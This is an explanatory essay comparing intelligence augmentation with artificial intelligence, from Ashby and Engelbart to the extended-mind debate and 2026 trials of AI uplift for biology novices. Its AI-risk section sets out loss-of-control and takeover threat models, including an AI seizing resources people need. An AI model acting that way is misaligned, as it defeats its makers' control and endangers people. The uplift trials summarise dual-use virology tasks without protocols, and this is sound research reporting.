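# Intelligence augmentation by tools and information access, and its bearing on AI risk

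## What do "artificial intelligence" and "intelligence augmentation" mean?

Intelligence augmentation (IA) means increasing what humans can do cognitively by any means, such as writing, slide rules, search engines, drugs or brain implants. Some writers call it "intelligence amplification". Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that do cognitive work themselves, with or without a human directing them. Researchers have pursued both since the 1950s, often with the same hardware, and some have seen both as ways to reach an intelligence well beyond that of any human now alive.

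The two definitions overlap, and repairing a van whose engine stalls once it is warm shows where. A mechanic with only eyes, ears, memory and reasoning can infer that heat is affecting some part, perhaps a sensor. Unaided intelligence is what a person can work out in this way, without external tools or records. With the maker's manual, the mechanic can also find the fault chart, look up the electrical resistance of a healthy sensor, and measure the one in the van. Other people worked out that knowledge years ago, but the mechanic still has to find the page, match the symptoms and choose the test. Information access is this ability to find and use knowledge held outside one's head.

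With an AI assistant, the mechanic types in the symptoms and gets back a ranked list of four likely causes, with a test for each. The AI does some of the reasoning, since nobody ranked the causes for this van in advance. The mechanic still directs the work, rejects one suggestion because that part is new, and decides when the job is done. In the last case, no mechanic is involved. An AI reads the van's sensors, runs the tests, settles on a cause and orders the part, and the owner learns of this only afterwards.

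The manual is IA without AI, and the unattended diagnosis is more or less AI without IA. The assistant is both, because a machine does cognitive work and a person can do more as a result. The same model could be used in the assistant and in the unattended system, so examining the model isn't enough to tell which term applies. That depends on who does the thinking and who directs it, and to what degree.

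### Where the terms came from

Both ideas got their names at about the same time. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), ended his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a page on "amplifying intelligence". His argument starts from a crane, whose driver lifts a heavy load by moving a lever. For the practical purpose of loading a ship, the crane amplifies the driver's power, although strictly speaking it amplifies nothing, since the power comes from coal.

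Ashby thought the same method worked for selection, by which he meant picking the right item from a set of possibilities. Suppose a water bath's temperature needs correcting 100 times a day, each time up or down, which makes 36,500 two-way choices a year. If someone instead builds a thermostat by making, say, 1,000 two-way design choices, all 36,500 corrections will be right, an amplification of about 36 times. Ashby added that solving a problem is largely and perhaps entirely a matter of appropriate selection, and that intelligence tests mostly score people on it. If so, intellectual power can be amplified much as physical power can.

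That argument doesn't require a human operator. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives the example of a chess program. A program that relies on the programmer to list every good move can play no better than the programmer, but one that searches more alternatives than the programmer could and learns from its own wins and losses can play better. Most people would now call the second program AI. The engineer Douglas Engelbart credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplification" but at first rejected it. Engelbart's (1963) *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* adopted it only in a special sense, in which the amplified intelligence belongs to a trained person together with their tools, language and methods.

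The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in the mathematician John McCarthy's proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal, which Dr. Dobb's reprinted, rests on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its aims include machines that use language, form abstractions and "improve themselves". Artificial intelligence and intelligence augmentation had not yet diverged much as fields. In the same year, McCarthy co-edited the volume that included Ashby's paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", according to the bibliography in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*.

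In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of what he did during the hours he thought of as work. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: hunting for information, calculating and plotting graphs. He was the only subject, and said he hoped he wasn't typical. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. Licklider also wanted computers to help frame the problem. Ashby's picture leaves that part out because it takes the set of possibilities as given, and much of the difficulty in research lies in finding out what the possibilities are.

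Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that designers had meant to automate fully but couldn't, where the operators just fill the gaps. A mechanic who fits whatever part the AI names, without asking why, has ended up in that role. Licklider also expected the partnership to be temporary, because he thought machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much militarily significant thinking. That left perhaps 15 years in which to use the partnership, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

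Engelbart turned the idea into a research programme. His report for the Stanford Research Institute, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), covered the first phase. The programme aimed to help people understand complicated situations and solve problems in them, either faster and better than before or where they previously couldn't at all. In an interview for Robohub, *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), the journalist John Markoff describes two laboratories that followed, each about a mile from Stanford University. McCarthy wanted to build a machine that could simulate human capabilities, which he thought might take a decade, while Engelbart wanted to extend the capabilities of people who did intellectual work. Markoff says the research communities that grew from the two laboratories hardly spoke to each other.

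Money contributed to the split between artificial intelligence and intelligence augmentation. *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009) traces the rivalry between AI, whose founders wanted an "artificial rival" to human intelligence, and human-computer interaction, the field concerned with making computers useful to their users. Funding and students moved to human-computer interaction when AI disappointed, and returned when AI revived. The two sides were never fully separate, though. Licklider, whose essay is a founding text of intelligence augmentation, later ran the US defence research office that paid for much of early AI.

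### Vinge's four routes

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the two traditions into a single forecast at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

1. Computers "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with the people using them, wake up as a superhuman entity.
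3. The interface between a person and a computer becomes so intimate that one may reasonably count the user as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biological science improves the human intellect itself.

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. The first is AI. He grouped the second and third, networks and human-computer interfaces, under "Intelligence Amplification" (IA), and he counted even an improvement in access to information as in some sense a gain over natural intelligence. The fourth is changing the brain itself, for instance by genetics or drugs, to raise unaided intelligence. This is also IA on the broad definition, and Vinge himself listed it there by 2005. The first three routes all depend on better computer hardware, which had been improving so steadily that he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *The Technological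 Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) keeps those dates, and the range ends in four years.

Vinge thought it very likely that IA was "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved (presumably by evolution, though he doesn't say). He argued that building up from what we already are ought to be easier than first "figuring out what we really are" and then making machines that are all of that. He also cited some precedents that he called conjectural, including the speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals.

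So far this looks like the wrong bet, as large AI models have arrived first. In 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and by early 2026 some 700 million people were using such systems weekly, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert report of the same name. The systems have since gone well beyond gold-medal standard, while no implant or drug has improved the human brain to a comparable degree.

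Vinge's argument fairly clearly went wrong in assuming that AI builders would have to understand human intelligence before they could reproduce it. They instead trained very large neural networks, mostly on things people had written, and got a great deal of capability without understanding much about how people think or even how the networks work. A solved problem also isn't always a good foundation. Evolution produced a working brain, but not one designed to be extended, and Vinge admitted that adding a high-bandwidth connection to the brain's existing pathways would be vastly harder than tapping into a nerve.

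Some evidence supports his view. He expected advances in AI to feed IA and vice versa, and most people who use an AI model use it as the mechanic does, as an assistant. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 safety report concluded that, for the time being, AI agents complemented humans more than they replaced them. Agents have improved quickly since, so that judgement may not hold. Neither AI nor IA has yet produced superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. But the expectation that augmented humans would be well ahead by now has failed.

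### The intelligence explosion and the transition

Why would anyone expect progress to run away once it passed the human level? The standard answer comes from the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked as a codebreaker alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. It appears in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and takes only a few steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
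2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligence repeatedly produces greater intelligence. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was hopeful about this, and he opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early.

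The idea was a little older than the paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) notes that Good described it in 1959, and quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to outstrip us soon after they began to think, and at some stage to take control. In a later version, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, the machine initially needs only to surpass humans at designing AI. It can then improve itself, which makes it better at improving itself, and its other abilities follow.

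The argument depends most on the third step, which yields better machines but doesn't establish how much better or how soon. If every redesign brings a smaller gain than the last, the process peters out. People who kept improving the tools they use to make tools might set off something similar, since the steps don't strictly require the designer to be a machine. Early forecasters did badly on dates. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. Grudin recalls that in 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and that in 1970 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Good's argument doesn't depend on a date, so this record counts more against the forecasters' timing than against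 the argument.

"The transition", which Vinge called the Singularity, is the passage to a world in which greater-than-human intelligence drives events. An intelligence explosion is one way it could happen, but it could also come slowly. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might not agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to see any in a hard one.

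### AI risk, and two questions to keep apart

AI risk is the chance of catastrophe from AI. One of its three forms is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. MIRI thinks outright malevolence is a less likely cause than a goal that only looks safe to the designers. Once the machine is powerful enough, it may find that the best way to achieve that goal is to take over resources that people need to live. Alignment is the work of preventing this by making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

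Aligning an AI system with its user does not prevent misuse, because the user may want to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The remaining form of risk is extreme concentration of power. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, administer and work for them, but a small group whose machines did all of this would not. Vinge repeats the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer need citizens.

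According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 safety report instead sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Concentration of power is not one of these three categories, but it needs separate mention in discussing augmentation because it was one of Vinge's own worries about IA. He had hoped to find that IA was clearly the safer path, but came to fear that augmented individuals would form "a rather sinister elite".

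People tend to confuse two questions here. One is the conceptual question of whether a person with a library, a search engine or an AI assistant has more intelligence, or the same intelligence and better equipment. The other is about consequences: how much more such people can do, whether they could bring about the transition, and whether the world would be safer from AI with more of them in it. Answering the first question doesn't answer the second. Even if the manual does make the mechanic more intelligent, the gain may be far too small to start an explosion of any kind. Equipment that adds no intelligence can still let someone find the flaw in an AI system before the system does harm, or build a weapon that they could never have built alone.

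## Is a person with tools and information more intelligent, or only better equipped?

A mechanic with a repair manual finds faults they would miss without it. Some people think the mechanic has improved, some think the mechanic and manual have improved as a pair, and others think only the equipment has. These views differ because people disagree about whether intelligence belongs to a brain, a person, or a person plus whatever they work with.

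### The pencil and the brick

Engelbart credited the pair. *Augmenting Human Intellect* lists four "augmentation means", the ways in which a culture extends what people can do with their basic capacities:

1. Artifacts are physical objects for handling materials or symbols.
2. Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, plus the symbols they attach to those concepts.
3. Methodology covers the methods, procedures and strategies with which people organise work towards a goal.
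4. Training brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they are of some use.

Engelbart called a trained human together with their language, artifacts and methodology an H-LAM/T system, or a human-tool system for short. Of these components, only the artifacts are physical tools. Someone with all our basic senses and mental capacities but none of our background couldn't drive a car through traffic or request a book from a library. In this framework, almost every adult is already heavily augmented.

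Abilities inside the system form a hierarchy. Writing a memo takes planning, developing the material, composing, producing a copy and distributing it, and an executive process that decides when to do each. A writer can do the first three entirely in their head for a short memo, but has to go back and forth between their head and successive drafts on paper for a long one. Engelbart imagined a writing machine with a pencil-shaped stylus that could read a line of old text for the machine to retype. The machine directly improves only copying. But once copying is easy, a writer can put thoughts down in any order and rearrange them later. This changes how people draft, which makes it practical to keep more elaborate working files. An improvement low in the hierarchy lets people reorganise the processes above it, and the new processes may then make use of low-level abilities that nobody had been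 able to exploit.

Engelbart concluded that intelligence comes from organisation, in brains as much as in computers. He used the example of a computer, whose behaviour a programmer can break down into smaller functions. A logic designer can break those down into circuits, and a physicist can go further, but none of them finds a part that is intelligent. In his view, tools add further levels of organisation to the ones evolution built. He could therefore say that a person and their tools, as a system, show more intelligence than an unaided human could, while the person's native intelligence is unchanged.

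The effect of a capability that doesn't exist yet is hard to test, so Engelbart's group took an existing one away by fastening a pencil to a brick and trying to write with it. Their writing was slower and less precise, they had to write larger to hurry, and writing a passage twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart then asked how civilisation would have developed if nobody had ever had a handier writing tool. He thought that commerce and government would have kept very different records, and that the effort of writing would have discouraged long calculations and carefully reasoned arguments.

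The group measured only handwriting. Extending the result to reasoning is a thought experiment, though a believable one for anybody who has tried long division without paper. The brick is more useful as a check on how we use the word "intelligent". Most people would say that the brick made writing harder but didn't make the writer less intelligent, in which case taking it off doesn't make anyone more intelligent either. Engelbart can accept that, because on his account the loss and the gain both belong to the system. But then "intelligent" no longer describes the person. A company director with 500 staff heads a very capable system, and nobody concludes from this that the director is clever.

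The boundary between the person and the equipment also shifts with use, because using a tool can change what a person can do without it. Engelbart expected the key decision on a hard problem to come out of the person's own "mental structure", and thought all the system's earlier activity was meant to get that structure into the right state. After a year with the fault chart, the mechanic diagnoses the common faults without opening it.

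### What a perfect score would measure

Vinge thought that better access to information is in some sense a gain in intelligence. As an example, he said that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation, even one without a network connection, could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test that existed in 1993.

That may have been optimistic. A workstation of the time could store a dictionary, do arithmetic and remember long strings of digits, but it's less clear how it could have helped with a puzzle about patterns of shapes. But if he was right, what would the score mean?

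An IQ score ranks a person against a large sample of people who took the test under fixed conditions. A score of 130 means doing better than about 98 per cent of them. The people in the sample had no workstation, so comparing them with a person who has one would be like timing a cyclist against runners. The test's makers could fix this by giving everyone in the sample a workstation. But if Vinge was right about how much a workstation helps, many of the scores would then bunch up near the top, and the test would no longer distinguish well between people.

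Psychologists ask people to define words because those who do this well without help also tend to do well at many other things. With a dictionary open, the same question mostly tests whether someone can use a dictionary, and with a notepad, a test of remembering digits tests almost nothing. The score of a person with these tools would still measure how well the two together answer that type of question, but it would no longer be much of a guide to how they would do at anything else. Each kind of work would have to be measured separately.

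Vinge's remark does fit jobs that consist of answering such questions. A customer whose van won't start doesn't care whether the mechanic remembered the diagnosis or looked it up. With the manual, a mechanic can reach a conclusion without being able to derive it. To an observer, this looks very much like greater intelligence until the van has a fault that the manual doesn't cover.

### Counting the choices

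Ashby's idea of intelligence as the power of appropriate selection offers a way to divide the credit between a person and their tools. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* measures selection by how much it reduces the number of possibilities. Narrowing *N* options to *M* takes log₂(*N*/*M*) bits, and the bits from successive selections add up. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so someone who makes a 2-bit selection and then a 3-bit one still needs another 0.7 bits, whatever method they use.

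Suppose that an engineer has to find the one design among 1,024 that will work:

- The whole choice takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.
- A program cuts the list to 8 designs, which supplies log₂(1,024/8) = 7 bits.
- The engineer picks one of the 8, which supplies the other 3 bits.

An engineer who could reliably supply only 3 bits would narrow the list to 128 designs when working alone, and then have to guess. With the program, the same engineer finds the right design whenever it is among the 8. If the program wrongly discards the right design in one case out of ten, the engineer will miss it in those cases, however skilled they are at choosing from the shortlist.

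Ashby called this sharing of the work "supplementation". In one of his examples, a husband decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest of the choice to his wife. In another, someone whose electricity supply fluctuates hundreds of times a second can't correct it by hand, but can choose a mains stabiliser from a catalogue that also lists a television set and a frequency changer. That choice takes about 1.6 bits, and the stabiliser then makes a year's worth of correct adjustments. Ashby admitted that the buyer depends so blatantly on the manufacturer that readers might refuse to call this amplification. He compared an amplifier to a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father lifts them for him. He answered, as he had for the crane, that the designers should remember that nothing is really amplified, but the users can forget it.

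The same arithmetic shows why the organisation of information matters. Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimated to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Testing them one by one is hopeless, even at a million a second. If the searcher can instead ask which half the atom is in, then which half of that half, and so on, the search takes just over four minutes at one question a second. A library catalogue helps a reader in roughly this way, by ruling out whole floors of books at once. This works only because librarians have already sorted the books into useful groups.

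Counting bits measures how many options have been eliminated, not how hard it was to see that they should be. A program might discard 1,016 of 1,024 designs because they're too big to fit in the casing, and leave eight that only an outstanding engineer could tell apart. By this count the program has done seven of the ten bits of selection, or 70 per cent, even though it has done almost none of the thinking. The count also leaves out the work of deciding what the design is for. In the definition on Principia Cybernetica Web, an intelligence amplifier generates options and selects those that meet a criterion set from outside, and people contribute their intelligence by choosing that criterion and building the machine.

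Ashby also thought the brain itself is a product of amplification. Genes can't specify an adult brain in full detail. They build something that learns, and the environment supplies much of the rest. If so, even unaided intelligence comes partly from outside the person, and the difference between a person's own ability and their equipment is a matter of degree.

### Otto's notebook

All of this assumes that the manual and the program are outside the mind. *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), argues that such things can be part of it. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain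 implant rotated the image just as fast, most people would count its work as part of the player's thinking, and the paper argues that the button's work should count too. Its general rule, usually called the parity principle, is that if something outside the head does a job we would readily call cognitive if it happened inside, it is part of the cognitive process.

Their best-known case extends this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same part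 in his life as memory does in hers.

The obvious objection is that Otto could lose the notebook. Perhaps the real mind is the package of abilities that a person carries everywhere, and the rest is an optional extra. Clark and Chalmers see something in this, but they reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when the person needs it. Brains aren't perfectly reliable either, as anyone who has been drunk knows. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

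1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it's relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it's there.

They consider the fourth open to argument. A guidebook that someone consults once would not qualify, and they thought the internet would probably fail on several counts for most people.

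*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of wrongly inferring that a thing is part of the thinking because it is closely connected to the thinker. The nerves that work a muscle are closely connected to it, but they aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa argue that whether a thing is part of cognition depends on what goes on inside it. Genuine cognition, they say, involves content that doesn't depend on convention, whereas the ink marks "53rd Street" have meaning only by convention.

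They also argue that brains process information in their own way, but their evidence is out of date. They point out that the brain can handle language, recognise faces and drive a car, while DVD players, phones and personal computers can't. Machines can now do all of these things, though not necessarily in the way brains do, so these differences in ability are no longer a good reason to think that only brains are the right kind of thing.

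Clark answers the pencil joke in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*. A single neuron in the visual part of a monkey's brain doesn't think either, but it's still part of a system that does. Clark claims only that the notebook belongs to a larger cognitive system, not that it is cognitive on its own. In reply to the objection about convention, he imagines Martians who can store snapshots of printed pages in their brains and read them later. We would surely call that memory, though the stored words have only conventional meanings. This seems to deal with the pencil, but it leaves open exactly how close a connection has to be. For that, Clark has to rely on the features of Otto's case, which come in degrees. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind, and notes that Adams and Aizawa grant that it's logically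 possible and deny only that it actually occurs.

*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) makes a simpler objection. Rupert accepts that thinking relies on the surroundings, often more than people realise. Someone looking for a friend in a room where they know nothing else is alive can look for signs of life instead of comparing every object with a detailed mental picture of the friend. The room makes the problem easier without becoming part of the mind. Rupert calls this "embedded" cognition. He adds that needing to know about one thing to understand another doesn't make the first part of the second. Historians can't fully explain Germany's invasion of Poland without the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If the embedded view explains the same facts, we should prefer it because it requires fewer changes to what we already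 think.

Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity. They find it pointlessly complicated to bring the notebook into every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be to explain Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory. It's hard to see what observation would settle this, since on either view Otto walks to 53rd Street and would be lost if someone stole the notebook. According to *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion*, Clark has acknowledged that the thesis may not be provable empirically. The question may matter more for ethics than for prediction, since Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

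Even if the extended mind thesis is entirely correct, it doesn't show that tools make people more intelligent. Otto's notebook makes him about as well informed as Inga. It adds to his beliefs and perhaps counts as part of him, but it doesn't make him better at working things out.

An AI model is a more interesting candidate than a notebook because it can work things out. Clark (2025) argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that seeing this should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. But an AI assistant only partly fits the features of Otto's case. It may be constantly to hand and easy to consult, but it composes answers the user has never seen before, so the user can't have accepted them in the past, and a sensible user doesn't accept them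 automatically. This has the odd result that checking the assistant's answers more carefully weakens its claim to be part of the user's mind.

An AI assistant is in some ways more like a colleague than a tool. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, place work with generative AI between creation that a person directs from within and extended creation, and consider it closer to social cognition than to the classic cases of extended cognition. *The extended hollowed mind* makes a related argument that comparing AI with calculators and search engines works when people hand over retrieval or routine procedures, but misleads when the model does the synthesis and arguing.

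Another question is who is extending whom. Clark has held that human cognition remains centred on the organism even when it spreads beyond the body. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this with the idea of "human-extended machine cognition", in which the human extends the machine. A mechanic who fits whatever part the AI names might be an example. Distributed cognition avoids choosing a centre by studying how people, artifacts and practices share the work. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts it with the extended mind, which asks when a resource becomes part of an individual. Engelbart's human-tool system looks closer to distributed cognition, since he never needed the tools to be part of anyone's mind.

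### Intelligence as IQ

*HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's essay on whether human intelligence amplification could make AI more dangerous, uses the term much more narrowly than Engelbart or Vinge did. Benson-Tilsen defines it as any method that increases a living person's intelligence, or that produces future people who can expect to be more intelligent than they would otherwise have been, and acknowledges that this definition is vague. The essay is mainly about large increases of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius.

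Benson-Tilsen's essay defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems on which thinking is the bottleneck, as opposed to strength or money. That covers mathematics and engineering, but also judgement, creativity, charisma and empathy. It leaves out kindness and determination. Read literally, the definition makes a mechanic with a repair manual more intelligent than the same mechanic without one, since the manual helps solve more of these problems. In practice, though, Benson-Tilsen settles on IQ, because a trait that's hard to measure is hard to increase. People take IQ tests unaided, so a better search engine leaves everyone's IQ unchanged. The essay excludes tools only through this choice of measure, and doesn't argue that they shouldn't count. Benson-Tilsen concedes that IQ is far from capturing everything and that increasing only what's measurable could have distorting effects.

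The best reason to prefer the narrow definition is probably that unaided ability is general. The manual helps with one model of van, while greater unaided ability should help with problems that nobody has written a manual for, and with deciding which manuals to believe. In Ashby's terms, it provides bits of selection that a person can apply to almost anything. It's also useful to have a separate name for the methods that might increase unaided ability, because they work on the brain or the genes and raise very different practical questions from a search engine.

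But the definition treats people as equals even when they can do very different things. If two aircraft engineers have the same IQ, but one has modern simulation software and the other has a slide rule, an airline that needs a new wing by next year should care a great deal about which one designs it.

### Choosing a definition by its use

Engelbart's whole system is the right unit for predicting what people will do. A forecast of how many people can repair a van, or find a flaw in a piece of software, has to account for their manuals, programs and training as well as their unaided intelligence, which affects how much they get out of their tools. The forecast is the same whether or not the manual counts as part of the mechanic's mind.

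Comparing minds requires something closer to the narrow definition, or at least equal conditions. Equal conditions are manageable for two job applicants. They are harder to arrange for a person and an AI model, because a model trained on a large library already retains much of what the person would have to look up. A closed-book exam is therefore a different test for each of them, and a claim that one is more intelligent than the other doesn't mean much unless it specifies what each was allowed to use.

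The hardest case is forecasting an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement to help produce the next. The relevant ability is therefore making better tools or better brains, and it doesn't matter whether that ability is in someone's head. A gain in IQ could contribute, and so could a better library if it speeds up research. A library's contribution is limited because it contains only what people have already found out, though readers can sometimes combine old findings into new ones.

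This suggests measuring the whole system, but the total can hide a change in how the work is divided between the person and the program. If the program used by the engineer with 1,024 designs improved by one bit a year, its shortlist would shrink from eight designs to four, then two, then one in the third year. The choice would still take 10 bits, and the right design would come out each time. Someone who watched only the results would see no change, even though the engineer's share had fallen from three bits to none and intelligence augmentation had become artificial intelligence.

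## How much does access to information change what a person can do?

A mechanic can read in the manual which bolt to undo and still not manage it, because the bolt has rusted and they've never dealt with a rusted bolt before. Most hard tasks take several kinds of ability, and a person can look up only some of them. Four are worth separating:

1. Facts are things that somebody can state in a sentence, such as the electrical resistance of a healthy sensor.
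2. Procedure is knowing which steps to take, and in what order.
3. Hands-on skill is being able to carry out a step physically, such as pulling off a brittle hose without splitting it. People who have this skill often can't put it into words.
4. Judgement is noticing what matters, choosing what to try next, and realising that a source is wrong or doesn't apply.

Manuals and search engines mostly supply facts and procedures. A video can also teach some hands-on skills, and an AI model can tailor its answer to the user's situation, which starts to resemble judgement.

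Suppose that a repair succeeds only if the mechanic gets all four right, with chances *f* for the facts, *p* for the procedure, *s* for the skill and *j* for the judgement. If the four are independent, the chance of a successful repair is *f* × *p* × *s* × *j*. A perfect manual raises *f* and *p* to 1 and leaves *s* and *j* alone. Here are three people with invented numbers:

| Person | *f* | *p* | *s* | *j* | Success without manual | Success with perfect manual |
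|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic, unfamiliar van | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 15% | 86% |
| Office worker, same van | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2% | 12% |
| Mechanic who knows the van | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 77% | 86% |

Perfect information multiplies the chance of success by 1/(*f* × *p*), but can't raise that chance above *s* × *j*. The mechanic with the unfamiliar van and the office worker both become about 5.6 times as likely to succeed, but the mechanic can now usually fix the van, while the office worker still fails seven times out of eight. The multiplier alone is therefore a poor measure of what someone can do.

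In practice the four affect one another. People need judgement to find the right page of a manual and to notice when it covers last year's model, so those with poor judgement get less out of the same manual. Information can also build skill over weeks, because people learn from it what to practise and what a good result looks like.

### Novices at a desk

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a given tool than with what they already had, usually the internet. Two trials published in February 2026 measured the uplift that novices in biology get from AI models. Researchers study uplift in biology largely because governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people make biological weapons.

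Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems done at a computer. Ten of them, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between having AI models and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, with or without AI.

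Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. People in the internet-only condition had to avoid even the AI summaries at the top of Google's results. People in the AI condition could use several models and compare their answers.

AI access multiplied novices' odds of a right answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, which overstates the gain, because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they grow faster than accuracy. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. That is a big gain, but the novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

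The scores look low partly because full marks were hard to get. In several question sets, each question listed between 4 and 10 statements, and full marks required selecting all the true ones and no others. A random guess would succeed one time in 16 with 4 statements and one time in 1,024 with 10.

Four of the sets had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. On questions about handling human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on general laboratory methods in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with AI.

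The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Extra time can't explain the whole result, since the internet-only novices had just as much and did very badly, but nobody knows what the experts would have scored with another hour. Motivation may matter too, since most of the people answering the written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for doing well. Someone bored with a hard question can easily paste it into a chatbot, but searching the literature for an hour takes persistence, so the gap may partly reflect how much effort the internet-only novices were willing to make.

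People with AI scored higher than people without it on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology problem, on which they scored 53.4% and people without AI scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given both groups the key scientific paper. If so, the result fits the breakdown above quite well, since AI added nothing once both groups had the main facts. It's weak evidence, because only about 15 people attempted each part and the researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

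People with AI access were still overconfident. When people said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. Most participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, but about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. The models alone often did better than the people using them.

### Novices at a laboratory bench

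Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied a similar question for physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

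The five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out the whole process. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and do the work without human help. They could try as often as they liked. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

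The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group was therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

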